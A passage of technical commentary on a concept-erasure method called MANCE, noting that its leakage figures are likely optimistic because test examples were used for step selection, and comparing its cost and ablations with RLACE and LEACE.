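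These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, for the same reason as RLACE's development scores. For methods that produce a series of edits, Avitan and colleagues use the test examples to choose the step with the lowest leakage, then report the result on those same examples. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a small leak could go undetected. The final probe was also a small neural network, like those that guided the edits, and the kernel experiments show that protection against one type of classifier may not extend to another.

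Avitan and colleagues also ran a version without the manifold constraint, which left between 5.7 and 10 points of leakage. That version also used one step size for all vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. MANCE took about eight minutes per run on a powerful graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. Using MANCE inside a running language model would require searching for each edited vector's neighbours in every round. The published results come from probes on stored representations, so they do not show whether a model would stop using the concept.
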